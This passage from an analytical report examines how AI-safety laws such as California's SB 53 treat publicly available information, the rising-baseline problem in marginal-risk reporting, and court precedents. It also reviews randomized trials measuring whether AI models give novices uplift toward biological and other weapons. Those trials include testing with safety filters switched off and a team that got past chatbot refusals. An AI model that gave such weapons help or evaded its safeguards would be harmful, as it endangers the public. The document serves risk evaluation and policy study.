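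A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by treating public availability as evidence about causation rather than as a complete defense. A developer could then show that the information was easy to find, and the state could respond that the attacker had relied entirely on the model. New York's June 2025 text, with its "substantial factor" test, would have worked roughly this way, but developers would have had less certainty.

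The but-for test has its own weakness when more sources contributed than were needed to cause the harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have become ill without its mine, so under a strict but-for test none of them is responsible. Courts in some jurisdictions hold each company liable anyway.

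If two chatbots give an attacker the same unpublished answer, each developer can argue that the other's answer would have been enough. SB 53 rules out that argument under its exclusion for publicly available information, but not under its "materially contribute" requirement. A court that insisted on but-for causation there might accept the argument from both developers.

### The opposite complaint

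Other critics thought SB 1047's ordinary-person wording made the exclusion too narrow, protecting developers only for common knowledge. Much published science is beyond most people, so these critics feared that a developer could be responsible for harm from a model that had only repeated or clarified material from a specialist journal.

The critics could point to human teachers. If a biologist's free video lectures explained published research clearly to thousands of students, and one viewer used them to help build a weapon, hardly anyone would blame the biologist. But if a large model had given an equally clear explanation, its developer could have faced a lawsuit from the Attorney General. Treating the two differently would discourage companies from making models that teach well.

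One answer is that the bill's wording concerned what ordinary people could reasonably access, not what they already knew or understood. A free journal article is accessible even to someone who cannot follow it. But this answer creates a problem for the bill's supporters, because Calvin's example of the obscure virology papers depended on the more generous reading that the critics feared. The sponsors could not easily reassure developers about specialist papers while also promising the public that the bill covered them.

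A better answer is that a chatbot does more than a lecturer, who gives everyone the same talk. The chatbot answers one person's questions and adjusts its explanations when he misunderstands. If a biologist gave months of private lessons to a man who then carried out an attack, the police would want to know what she had taught him and why. Also, a developer would not be liable merely because the harm fell within the bill, since the bill's central duty was to take reasonable care.

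The enacted laws largely remove this complaint by dropping the reference to an ordinary person. A smaller version of it remains because public information must be available in a "substantially similar form". An explanation that is much clearer than anything in print may not meet that test, so the exclusion protects developers less as their models get better at explaining. That is probably the right result for weapons, but it means developers cannot assume that the exclusion always covers explanations of published science.

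### How small increases add up

A further problem arises if earlier AI models count as part of what people already have. Suppose an attacker using no AI has a 1 percent chance of success, and ten companies release models one after another. Each model raises the chance by a fifth. All these numbers are invented, and the chance after *n* models is:

chance = 1% × 1.2ⁿ

| Models released | Chance of success | Increase over the previous model | Increase over having no AI |
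|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.20% | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
| 2 | 1.44% | 0.24 points | 0.44 points |
| 3 | 1.73% | 0.29 points | 0.73 points |
| 4 | 2.07% | 0.35 points | 1.07 points |
| 10 | 6.19% | 1.03 points | 5.19 points |

If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth, the attacker is about six times as likely to succeed after ten models as at the start. Suppose a law counted only models that added at least one percentage point. If each developer compared its model with the one before, the law would miss the first nine models and catch the tenth. If each compared its model with a world without AI, the law would catch the fourth and every later one. A law that counted only models that increased the chance by half or more would catch none of them when each was compared with the one before, but would catch the third and every later one when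 each was compared with a world without AI.

The blog essay *marginal risk is bs* points out that developers could also make each increase smaller by releasing models more often. If twenty models each raised the chance by about 9.5 percent, the chance would still end at 6.19 percent, but the largest increase, from the last model, would be only 0.54 points. No model would reach the one-point threshold when compared with the one before it, although the total danger would be the same.

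*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which they used, and warned that with a post-AI baseline every model could look safe while the total risk became unacceptable.

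The Senate versions of California's SB 1047 probably kept earlier large models out of the baseline, while the June 5 and June 20 versions could let them in. Under the final text, only the increases from covered models would have counted in full, in the table's terms.

SB 53 avoids the problem most fully, because it does not count foundation models as public sources. The tenth developer has to compare its model's answers with books, papers and websites, just as the first did. But web pages written by chatbots could still bring earlier models' answers into the baseline, and the "materially contribute" argument could make the previous model the baseline again.

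### Replies to the rising-baseline argument

This calculation assumes that each model's help multiplies the last and that nobody responds. Kapoor and colleagues' method includes assessing whether defences can adapt, which matters a good deal here. If better defences cut the chance of success by a tenth after every release, each step would raise that chance by only 8 percent, and ten models would take it to about 2.2 percent instead of 6.2. The chance would still more than double, and a developer that compared its model only with the previous one would not notice the increase.

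The essay *marginal risk is bs* argues that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, the total rises by 10 percent, but concedes that such sums can overstate the danger. Once one model is enough to cause a disaster, a second equally dangerous model adds less risk. Models built in similar ways may also fail or succeed together, so their risks do not simply add up. For weapons, this means ten near-identical chatbots would probably not help an attacker ten times as much as one.

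Another defence of the moving baseline is that other industries use something like it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle applied by European transport regulators, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk does not rise if the two are equally safe, whereas a new AI model is generally used alongside existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparisons with a moving baseline could let the total risk increase unnoticed.

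Both sides have used a closer comparison, to biological laboratories. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the added risk of one more to be fairly low. *marginal risk is bs* argues that a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of causing a pandemic through carelessness is not excused by a second careless laboratory nearby. The examples are compatible, because the extra laboratory is tolerable partly due to the strict outside oversight that applies to all of them. None of the three state laws sets a limit on the total risk from AI models.

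NTIA counted models with public weights as part of the baseline, but it cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not make it wise to release an unsafe open model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with internet searches but calls comparisons with every available model inappropriate, on the grounds that models without adequate safeguards are already widespread and would make dangerous new ones look acceptable.

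There is good reason to compare a new model with existing ones when deciding whether to ban it. If a free model already gives everyone the same help, banning the next one will do little for safety and will deprive its users of its benefits. NTIA's condition about weights that were already public suited that decision, since nobody can withdraw them. A law that only requires developers to assess and disclose risks is meant to show officials and the public how large the danger has become. A baseline without AI models does that better, so SB 53's choice of sources suits a disclosure law.

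If a developer compares its model only with non-AI sources, readers of its report could mistake an existing danger for a new one when free models already give the same answers. Developers could address this by publishing how far their model exceeds non-AI sources and how far it exceeds models already in use. Both figures would be hard to produce. NTIA's 2024 report called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

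Later arguments about open models have tried to keep the comparison without treating it as final. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It recommends the heaviest testing and monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. It also warns that a comparison at release does not show how much harm the model could cause later. Users can modify published weights in ways the developer never tested, so an open model that added nothing at release may add something a year later, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

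## How courts have judged whether information was already public

A judge applying the exclusion would have to decide whether a particular answer was already public. No court is known to have ruled on that under any of the AI laws, but courts have ruled on whether information was already public in cases about inventions, business secrets and a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. None of those cases involved an AI model, so a lawyer could cite them only by analogy, and a judge could reject the comparison.

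### Patents and the skilled searcher

The wording of patent law comes closest to that of the exclusion. The government refuses a patent if the public already had the invention, and an earlier "printed publication" that describes the invention is enough to defeat an application. To decide whether a document qualifies, courts look mainly at whether it was "publicly accessible", a phrase SB 53 also uses.

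The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) tells its examiners in *“Printed Publications” as Prior Art* (2024) that a document is publicly accessible if people with an interest and ordinary skill in the subject could locate it with reasonable diligence. Nobody has to prove that anyone read it.

A document held in a single library can count as public. In *In re Hall* (1986), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, ruled against Leo Hall's patent claims because of a doctoral thesis in the library of Freiburg University in West Germany. To count against Hall, the thesis had to be public before February 27, 1978, a year before he applied. The library received it on November 4, 1977, and the head of its loan department estimated that readers could get it by early December. Hall objected that nobody had shown exactly when the library catalogued the thesis, and that one thesis in one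 library was not accessible enough. The court rejected both arguments and accepted the library's normal routine as evidence of the date. The thesis had a German title, but the court did not treat the language as an obstacle.

In *In re Carol F. Klopfenstein and John L. Brent, Jr* (2004), the Federal Circuit ruled that slides shown on poster boards were a printed publication, even though no library held them and the presenters handed out no copies. The two inventors had found that processing soy fibre twice made it better at lowering cholesterol. About two years before they applied for a patent, they and a colleague pasted 14 printed slides onto poster boards and displayed them for two and a half days at a meeting of cereal chemists and for less than a day at Kansas State University. The court considered how long the display lasted, how expert the audience was, whether the presenters could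 reasonably expect nobody to copy it, and how easy copying would have been. A chemist would have needed to note down only a few slides, because the rest mostly repeated what the field already knew.

A document can also be open in theory and still fail the test because nobody could realistically find it. USPTO's guidance includes these examples, most of which went against the person claiming that the document was public:

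| Document | Who could reach it | Publicly accessible? |
|---|---|---|
| Student theses in a chemistry library (*In re Cronyn*, 1989) | Anyone willing to go through a shoe box of index cards filed by student name | No |
| Report in an online library (*Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard*, 2018) | Anyone willing to skim possibly hundreds of titles, since the site listed reports only by author or year and its keyword search was unreliable | No |
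| Reports on a military computer system (*Northern Telecom v. Datapoint*, 1990) | About fifty organisations working on the project | No |
| Newsgroup post (*Suffolk Technologies v. AOL*, 2014) | Specialists who followed the newsgroup | Yes |

Price may not matter much in deciding whether information is public. In *Centripetal Networks v. Cisco Systems* (2021), the Federal Circuit treated a manual as public even though people could get it only by buying a $25,000 product and the seller kept it behind a password. The ruling would support treating expensive industry reports as public under SB 53.

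The final text of SB 1047, by contrast, refers to an ordinary person, who would be unlikely to look for a chemistry thesis in Freiburg. SB 53 drops the ordinary person but keeps "publicly accessible", so a developer could argue that the Legislature accepted a standard like patent law's, which is based on what a specialist could find.

A regulator's best reply is that the two laws have different purposes. A broad view of what is public stops an inventor from using patent law to take back something people already have, but under SB 53 it reduces what a developer has to tell the public. A skilled searcher is also an odd standard for a law concerned with chatbots giving expert help to non-experts.

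The *Hall* opinion also requires that the document let a skilled reader make the invention "without further research or experimentation". This helps the regulator when a model supplies a step that a published paper leaves out, because the paper may be easy to find but does not contain what the model told the user.

### Public facts in many places

Patent law also has a rule about information scattered over several documents. The Federal Circuit applied it in *Kyocera Wireless Corp v. ITC* (2008) to the GSM standard, the technical specifications for second-generation mobile networks. The chipmaker Qualcomm tried to defeat a rival's patent by showing that the standard already described the invention. The International Trade Commission had found that the standard was not public, but the court disagreed, noting that a 700-page book about it had sold more than 25,000 copies.

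Qualcomm still lost on this point. To show that an invention is not new, a challenger must find every element of it in a single document. The GSM standard consisted of hundreds of specifications that about ten groups had written at different times, so the court treated it as many documents. Qualcomm's own witness, one of the world's leading experts on the standard, had not read all of it and knew of nobody who had.

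*Kyocera* would strengthen a regulator's argument that "a source" in SB 53 means a single document. But a patent can also fail because the invention was obvious, and an examiner assessing obviousness may combine several documents if a skilled person would have had reason to do so. The court in *Kyocera* did not consider obviousness because Qualcomm raised it too late. A developer could argue by analogy that a combination any competent specialist would make is public. SB 53 makes this argument difficult because an obvious combination that nobody has written down is not available in a "substantially similar form". A judge might still accept it when the combination is trivial, such as applying a unit conversion from one table to a figure from another.

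Trade secret law relies more on effort. Most states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law whose definition appears in Case Western Reserve University's research guide *Trade Secrets*. Information qualifies if it is valuable because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The definition expressly includes compilations, so a collection can be secret even if every item in it is public.

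Information that others can readily ascertain is not a trade secret. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Laird*, a 1993 dispute over the location of potential oil fields, the Indiana Supreme Court held that information may not be readily ascertainable if getting it independently takes a substantial investment of time, expense or effort. For example, suppose a nursery spends three years working out from 400 public bulletins which apple varieties grow best on which soils. Its table of results can be a trade secret if a rival would also need three years to produce it, but not if the rival could do so in an afternoon.

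The "readily ascertainable" test in trade secrets law is close to the test of difficulty in the Senate versions of SB 1047. It would give a judge a sensible way to separate a combination of public information that takes an afternoon to assemble from one that takes years. But California left "readily ascertainable" out of the definition in its own trade secrets act, and SB 53 has no comparable words about effort, so a California judge would have little basis in either statute for adopting the test.

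A dispute over insurance quotes comes closer to what a language model does. Compulife generates life insurance quotes and let anyone look them up online. Competitors used a bot to copy millions of them and set up a rival service. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the individual quotes were public and not trade secrets. But it held that this did not automatically clear the competitors, according to Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020). Compulife had implicitly allowed people to take as many quotes as a human could, and a bot could take far more.

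The court also reasoned that taking enough of the quotes must at some point amount to taking the secret database behind them (Fish & Richardson, *Scraping of a Publicly Accessible Website Database May Be Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*). In 2024 it upheld a judgment against the competitors (Proskauer, *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret Misappropriation*, 2024).

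A model also gathers public material on a scale that no person could match, so a regulator might cite the Compulife case to argue that scale can matter legally. But Compulife owned the database, and the competitors were liable because of how they had acquired it, whereas there may be no earlier compilation for anyone to own when a model combines facts from 20 papers. The case still supports a narrower point, that a collection may be less public than the items in it.

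### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known American ruling on whether weapons information was already public concerns *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. In February 1979 it sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, describing how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data, which under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 includes all data on the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. The department offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine decided to publish, and the government sued.

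The magazine argued that the article contained only public information that anyone could find with a diligent search, a standard close to patent law's test for whether information is public. The government replied that some of the information had never appeared in print. It also claimed the power to classify public information if someone combined it into something dangerous enough.

On March 26, 1979, Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication of the disputed parts of Morland's article until *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* was decided. He found that scattered public sources contained some of the information, but that the article also included vital concepts he could not find in public. He described it as "more comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything published before. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed,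 even where the facts were public, to recognise which ones mattered, ask the right questions and make correct guesses.

Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from "blind alleys" and shorten the work. In answer to the magazine's claim that the information was fairly easy to get, Warren pointed out that only five countries had the bomb some twenty-six years after the first American explosion.

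Critics of the exclusion could use much of this reasoning. A model that picks the relevant facts out of a large literature does what Warren credited Morland with doing, and Warren's estimate of the time saved resembles a measure of uplift. The parallel with AI is an inference, but the Federation of American Scientists suggested in a brief filed in the case that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

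The magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the order in June, partly because two secret government reports had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos Scientific Library. The government had declassified them by mistake, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed the essential concepts. Warren refused in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). He ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, since the library had removed them as soon as officials noticed. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them.

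Warren also rejected several press accounts as too vague and speculative to count. Some were by Joe Manning, a reporter whom the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent to public libraries to see what he could find. Warren distinguished between specifying the key concepts and mentioning many that might or might not matter. This distinction would be useful in an AI case. Suppose a forum contains 30 rival theories about a technical problem and a model identifies the correct one for a user. Even though the theory was already public, the fact that it was correct may not have been.

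Arguing about what is public can give information away. Erwin Knoll, editor of The Progressive, told MPR (1979) that the order blocking the magazine's hydrogen bomb article also stopped him from discussing other published material, because confirming or denying it would offer clues to the article's contents. Judge Robert Warren heard the June arguments in closed court. A developer that published its search results to prove that a dangerous answer was public would likewise show readers where to find it, so it would have to give the evidence to a court or regulator in confidence.

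The case ended before any appeals court decided whether Warren was right. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reports that a local newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb in September, and that the government stopped trying to block the article a day later. The magazine published the article in November (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Warren's opinions are therefore the preliminary rulings of one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow them. A lawyer could cite them as an example of careful comparison, but would have to explain why the comparison stopped mattering once a newspaper printed the letter.

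### Bomb-making instructions and free speech

To issue the order, Warren had to find an exception to the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. Courts presume that orders stopping publication in advance are unconstitutional, but he compared the article to information about wartime troop movements, which the Supreme Court had said a government could keep out of print. He reasoned that a court could later lift a ban imposed by mistake, while mistakenly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war.

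In 1996, Congress asked the Justice Department to study how easily people could get instructions for making bombs and whether the government could restrict them. The department's 1997 report found that anyone interested could easily get detailed instructions from reference books, underground publications and the internet. It concluded that the Constitution generally protects publishing such material to the public, but that the government could punish people who passed it on to help someone commit a crime, or who knew that a particular recipient planned to use it for one.

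In 1999 Congress passed a statute, now section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, that follows this distinction. It prohibits teaching or distributing information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. The statute has no exception for public information, so reading a library book on explosives aloud to someone the reader knows is planning an attack could be a crime.

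The free-speech argument for the exclusion concerns people who do not intend harm. A state that punished a developer for repeating a library book would have to justify not punishing the library, which turns the fairness argument into a constitutional one. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), after a newspaper printed a crime victim's name from a police report. It reasoned that punishing the press for spreading information that is already public is unlikely to achieve much. The exclusion removes the cases in which a statute would be easiest to challenge.

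This argument is stronger for a liability bill such as SB 1047 than for the enacted disclosure laws. A developer could still object that the state was forcing it to publish assessments, but leaving public information out of an assessment only shortens what the developer must publish. Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers.

A law could also protect speech by requiring criminal intent or knowledge, as the 1999 statute does. Such a law would hardly ever apply to AI developers, because a company rarely knows what a particular user is planning and almost never wants an attack to succeed. The exclusion instead depends on whether the information was already public, so it can leave some dangerous help uncovered even when a developer had good reason to suspect the user.

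### What a judge could use

The older rulings could settle some disputes over the exclusion, especially about evidence. Under USPTO's guidance, a web page counts as public from the day it was posted, and examiners presume that a copy in the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, was accessible at the time stamped on it. An undated page cannot defeat a patent unless there is other evidence of its date. A judge could adopt all three rules for SB 53, but those rules would not determine whether the relevant date is that of the model's release, its answer or the attack, because the patent statute sets the cutoff date in patent cases.

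Patent law also supports the regulator on the burden of proof. Anyone who relies on a publication to defeat a patent must show that it was accessible, and a developer relying on a public source is in much the same position. *Hall* suggests that the proof need not be elaborate. The court there found a librarian's account of normal practice sufficient, partly because Hall offered no evidence against it.

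The precedents are less helpful on leaks. Warren's opinion supports a regulator who argues that a document does not become public by being briefly released by mistake, but he relied on a rule that only official disclosure can put classified information in the public domain. Most of the information a chatbot can provide was never classified, so that rule would apply to only a few cases. Trade secret law's requirement of "proper means" would also count against treating a stolen report as public, but SB 53 has no such requirement. If thousands of people had already downloaded the report, a judge would probably find it hard to ignore how the *Progressive* case ended.

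None of these tests settles how to treat text that a model wrote. USPTO's guidance treats a forum post as a possible publication if specialists could find it, regardless of who or what wrote it. A judge applying SB 53 would therefore have to decide without help from patent law whether a copied chatbot answer still counts as the model's output. Patent law also gives no help with small open-weight models, which courts had no reason to consider in the older cases.

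Personal advice is hard to compare with public information for a different reason. A patent's numbered claims define the invention, so a court can check each element against an earlier document. A 60-message conversation has no such list, so a judge would first have to decide what the model had contributed, and the two sides would describe that very differently.

Warren considered what the article added to the public record, but the only evidence he had was written statements from experts who flatly disagreed with each other. He turned down a suggestion to appoint an expert panel because he thought it would just produce more opinions. In an AI case, a judge could ask for measurements of how people perform with and without the model.

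## Trials that compare AI users with internet users

Since 2023, researchers have run trials that randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use an AI model and the web, and the other, the internet-only group, can use only the web. If the groups are large enough, random assignment evens out most differences in skill and motivation, so the gap between their results is an estimate of the model's uplift.

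The internet-only group provides the closest existing measurement of a public-information baseline. Most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

The same result can look large or small depending on how researchers express it. If 2 of 100 people succeed with the web alone and 6 of 100 succeed with both the web and the model, the uplift is four percentage points, and the success rate triples. Going from 50 to 54 is also an uplift of four points, but the rate rises by less than a tenth. Ratios therefore make gains look bigger on tasks that most people fail, which include many of the tasks in these trials.

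### The first two studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an early study published by the research organisation RAND, reported on teams of researchers who played attackers and wrote plans, which experts scored for feasibility. Eight randomly chosen teams had an AI assistant and the web, and four had only the web, according to a forum summary, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. Nobody tested whether the teams could have carried out their plans.

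RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the RAND study's p-value as 0.64 in its review of earlier trials. If the AI assistant had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one observed about 64 times in 100.

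Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so RAND added a team with long experience of language models. That team scored almost twice the average of the comparable teams, Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND inferred that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had access to AI. With only a dozen teams in the main comparison, differences that large could easily have hidden a modest benefit from the model.

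The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger and tested individuals. In it, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered written questions, and half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the web. Graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing which were written with AI help. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

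OpenAI's study cannot show that experts benefit more from AI than students do, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and the students had the ordinary one. A larger benefit for experts could therefore come from their skill or from the lack of refusals. OpenAI also acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects.

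Newer models have surpassed those tested in both studies. RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI's participants used GPT-4 without web browsing or any other tools. OpenAI's numerical results are now more dated than its use of an internet baseline.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The organisers assigned 77 to use AI models and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attended four-hour sessions in a laboratory, where they worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus.

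The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests switched off. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The organisers registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose whichever result looked best.

That outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five people with the web alone (6.6 percent). Measured by subtraction, the uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or having more than doubled it.

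So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence on its main question. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet-only group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Other results lean slightly towards a benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On the task where the gap came closest to statistical significance, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of some benefit. They chose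 this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

The trial also left out several difficulties a real attacker would face. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to obtain equipment, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. But they had only eight weeks, a limit an attacker would not have. The percentages therefore do not estimate anyone's chance of making a weapon.

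A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had made a similar comparison among employees with no laboratory experience. Gupta and colleagues say it had ten participants and showed a trend in favour of AI, which is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

### Why the laboratory result was so weak

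People have explained the result in two ways. The first is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice. A chatbot can describe a technique, but a beginner still has to carry it out by hand. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. This fits the explanation, because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

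The second explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that wrong advice explained part of the failure and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

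Which explanation is right affects what to expect from newer models. If manual skill is the main barrier, better advice will help beginners only a little, but if the main barrier was wrong advice, the next trial could find a much larger effect. Rodriguez and colleagues expect it might, but they studied the models' answers, and they concede that participants with correct advice might still have failed at the practical work. Testing their forecast would require repeating the trial with current models.

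SecureBio has also argued that the first explanation is less reassuring than people suppose. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. This is informed opinion based on their own years in laboratories, not a trial result, but it is still a reason not to treat one null result as proof that beginners are harmless.

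### Novices at computers

Beginners gain far more from AI when the whole task is done on a computer, or "in silico". Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments hard problems from eight tests. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

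Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI, and for most readers it overstates the gain. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent. These are the two ways of comparing them:

ratio of success rates = 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4

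ratio of odds = (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 3.9

The second figure is below 4.16 because the percentages are rounded. Calculated by subtraction, the uplift is about 12 percentage points, compared with minus 1.4 points on the laboratory trial's main outcome.

On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with the web scored 5.1 percent, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, and experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. The models often did better alone than the people using them, which suggests that a trial with ordinary users can underestimate what people skilled at using AI could achieve.

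In the one exception among the eight tests, the organisers gave every participant the main published paper on the subject. The internet-only group averaged 58.2 percent and the AI group 53.4 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper left participants to read rather than search, which removed most of the benefit of using AI. They also disclose that part of the instructions was accidentally missing and that the models sometimes refused to answer, so the test is a weak basis for a general rule.

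*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers from the two trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is a reasonable reading, though the trials also differed in their tasks, length and definitions of success. Both used models from around mid-2025, so neither shows what people can do with the models of late 2026.

### Plans for all four kinds of weapon

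Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran the largest of these trials and the only one to test chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately. They recruited 527 people with some scientific education but no expertise and asked them to write plans for imaginary attackers. As in RAND's study, nobody carried out a plan. Experts who did not know which participants had used the pre-release model judged the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

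The trial had three groups. One wrote plans with a traditional search engine, another wrote them with the model, and a third wrote them with the search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. This let the researchers test separately whether the model helped people create new plans and whether it helped them improve existing ones. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

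By that standard, the model gave material uplift for one of the four kinds of weapon. After the developers changed the model and its filters, a repeat test found that it no longer exceeded the threshold. In at least one domain, the two kinds of help moved in opposite directions, so a trial of only one could have been misleading.

The strict rule reduces false alarms but can also miss real help. A model that is very good at starting a plan but useless at revising one would not meet the double requirement, even though an attacker might need help only with starting. The main argument for the strict rule is that, with so many separate comparisons, some would look significant by chance.

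Developers have also run much smaller trials. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial in which participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4, but each group had only eight to ten people. Zhang and colleagues note that the results helped persuade Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. Results from such small groups can be a reason for concern, but one unusually able participant can change the average a lot.

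The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 comparison between two groups of ten people. The average scores were 0.4 and 6.6, but the median in both groups was zero, so a few people must have accounted for almost all of the gap. The gap was not statistically significant. The comparison group used another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of the web, so even a clear result would have measured the advantage over a rival's model, not over public information.

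### Keeping AI out of the internet-only group

A search engine may place an AI-generated summary above its links, and a participant who reads it has used a model even though she only ran a search. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* includes these summaries among the ways people ordinarily use language models. If participants in the internet-only group read them, the group no longer represents people without AI.

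The effect on the result is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the share of the internet-only group that gets the full benefit of AI. Then:

measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

Suppose the true uplift from AI is 20 percentage points. If one person in 20 in the internet-only group uses AI, the trial measures 19 points, and if half of them do, it measures 10. If everyone in that group reads AI answers as good as the model's, the trial measures no uplift, even though both groups are getting substantial help.

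The trials dealt with this in different ways:

| Study | What the comparison group could use | How the organisers kept AI out |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | The web | They ran the study before AI summaries became a standard part of search |
| OpenAI | The web | The same, and staff supervised the sessions |
| Hong and colleagues | The web, with forums open for reading only | Firewalls on devices and the network blocked chatbots and AI search summaries |
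| Zhang and colleagues | The web | Participants searched through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries |
| Gupta and colleagues | A traditional search engine | The paper describes no method of blocking AI summaries |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Another AI model | AI was the baseline |

Hong and colleagues took the strongest precautions but did not keep AI out completely. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI tools for help with the study. Removing the four from the analysis changed none of the conclusions. But the count relies on participants' honesty, and they went home every evening for eight weeks to phones and computers that the firewall did not cover.

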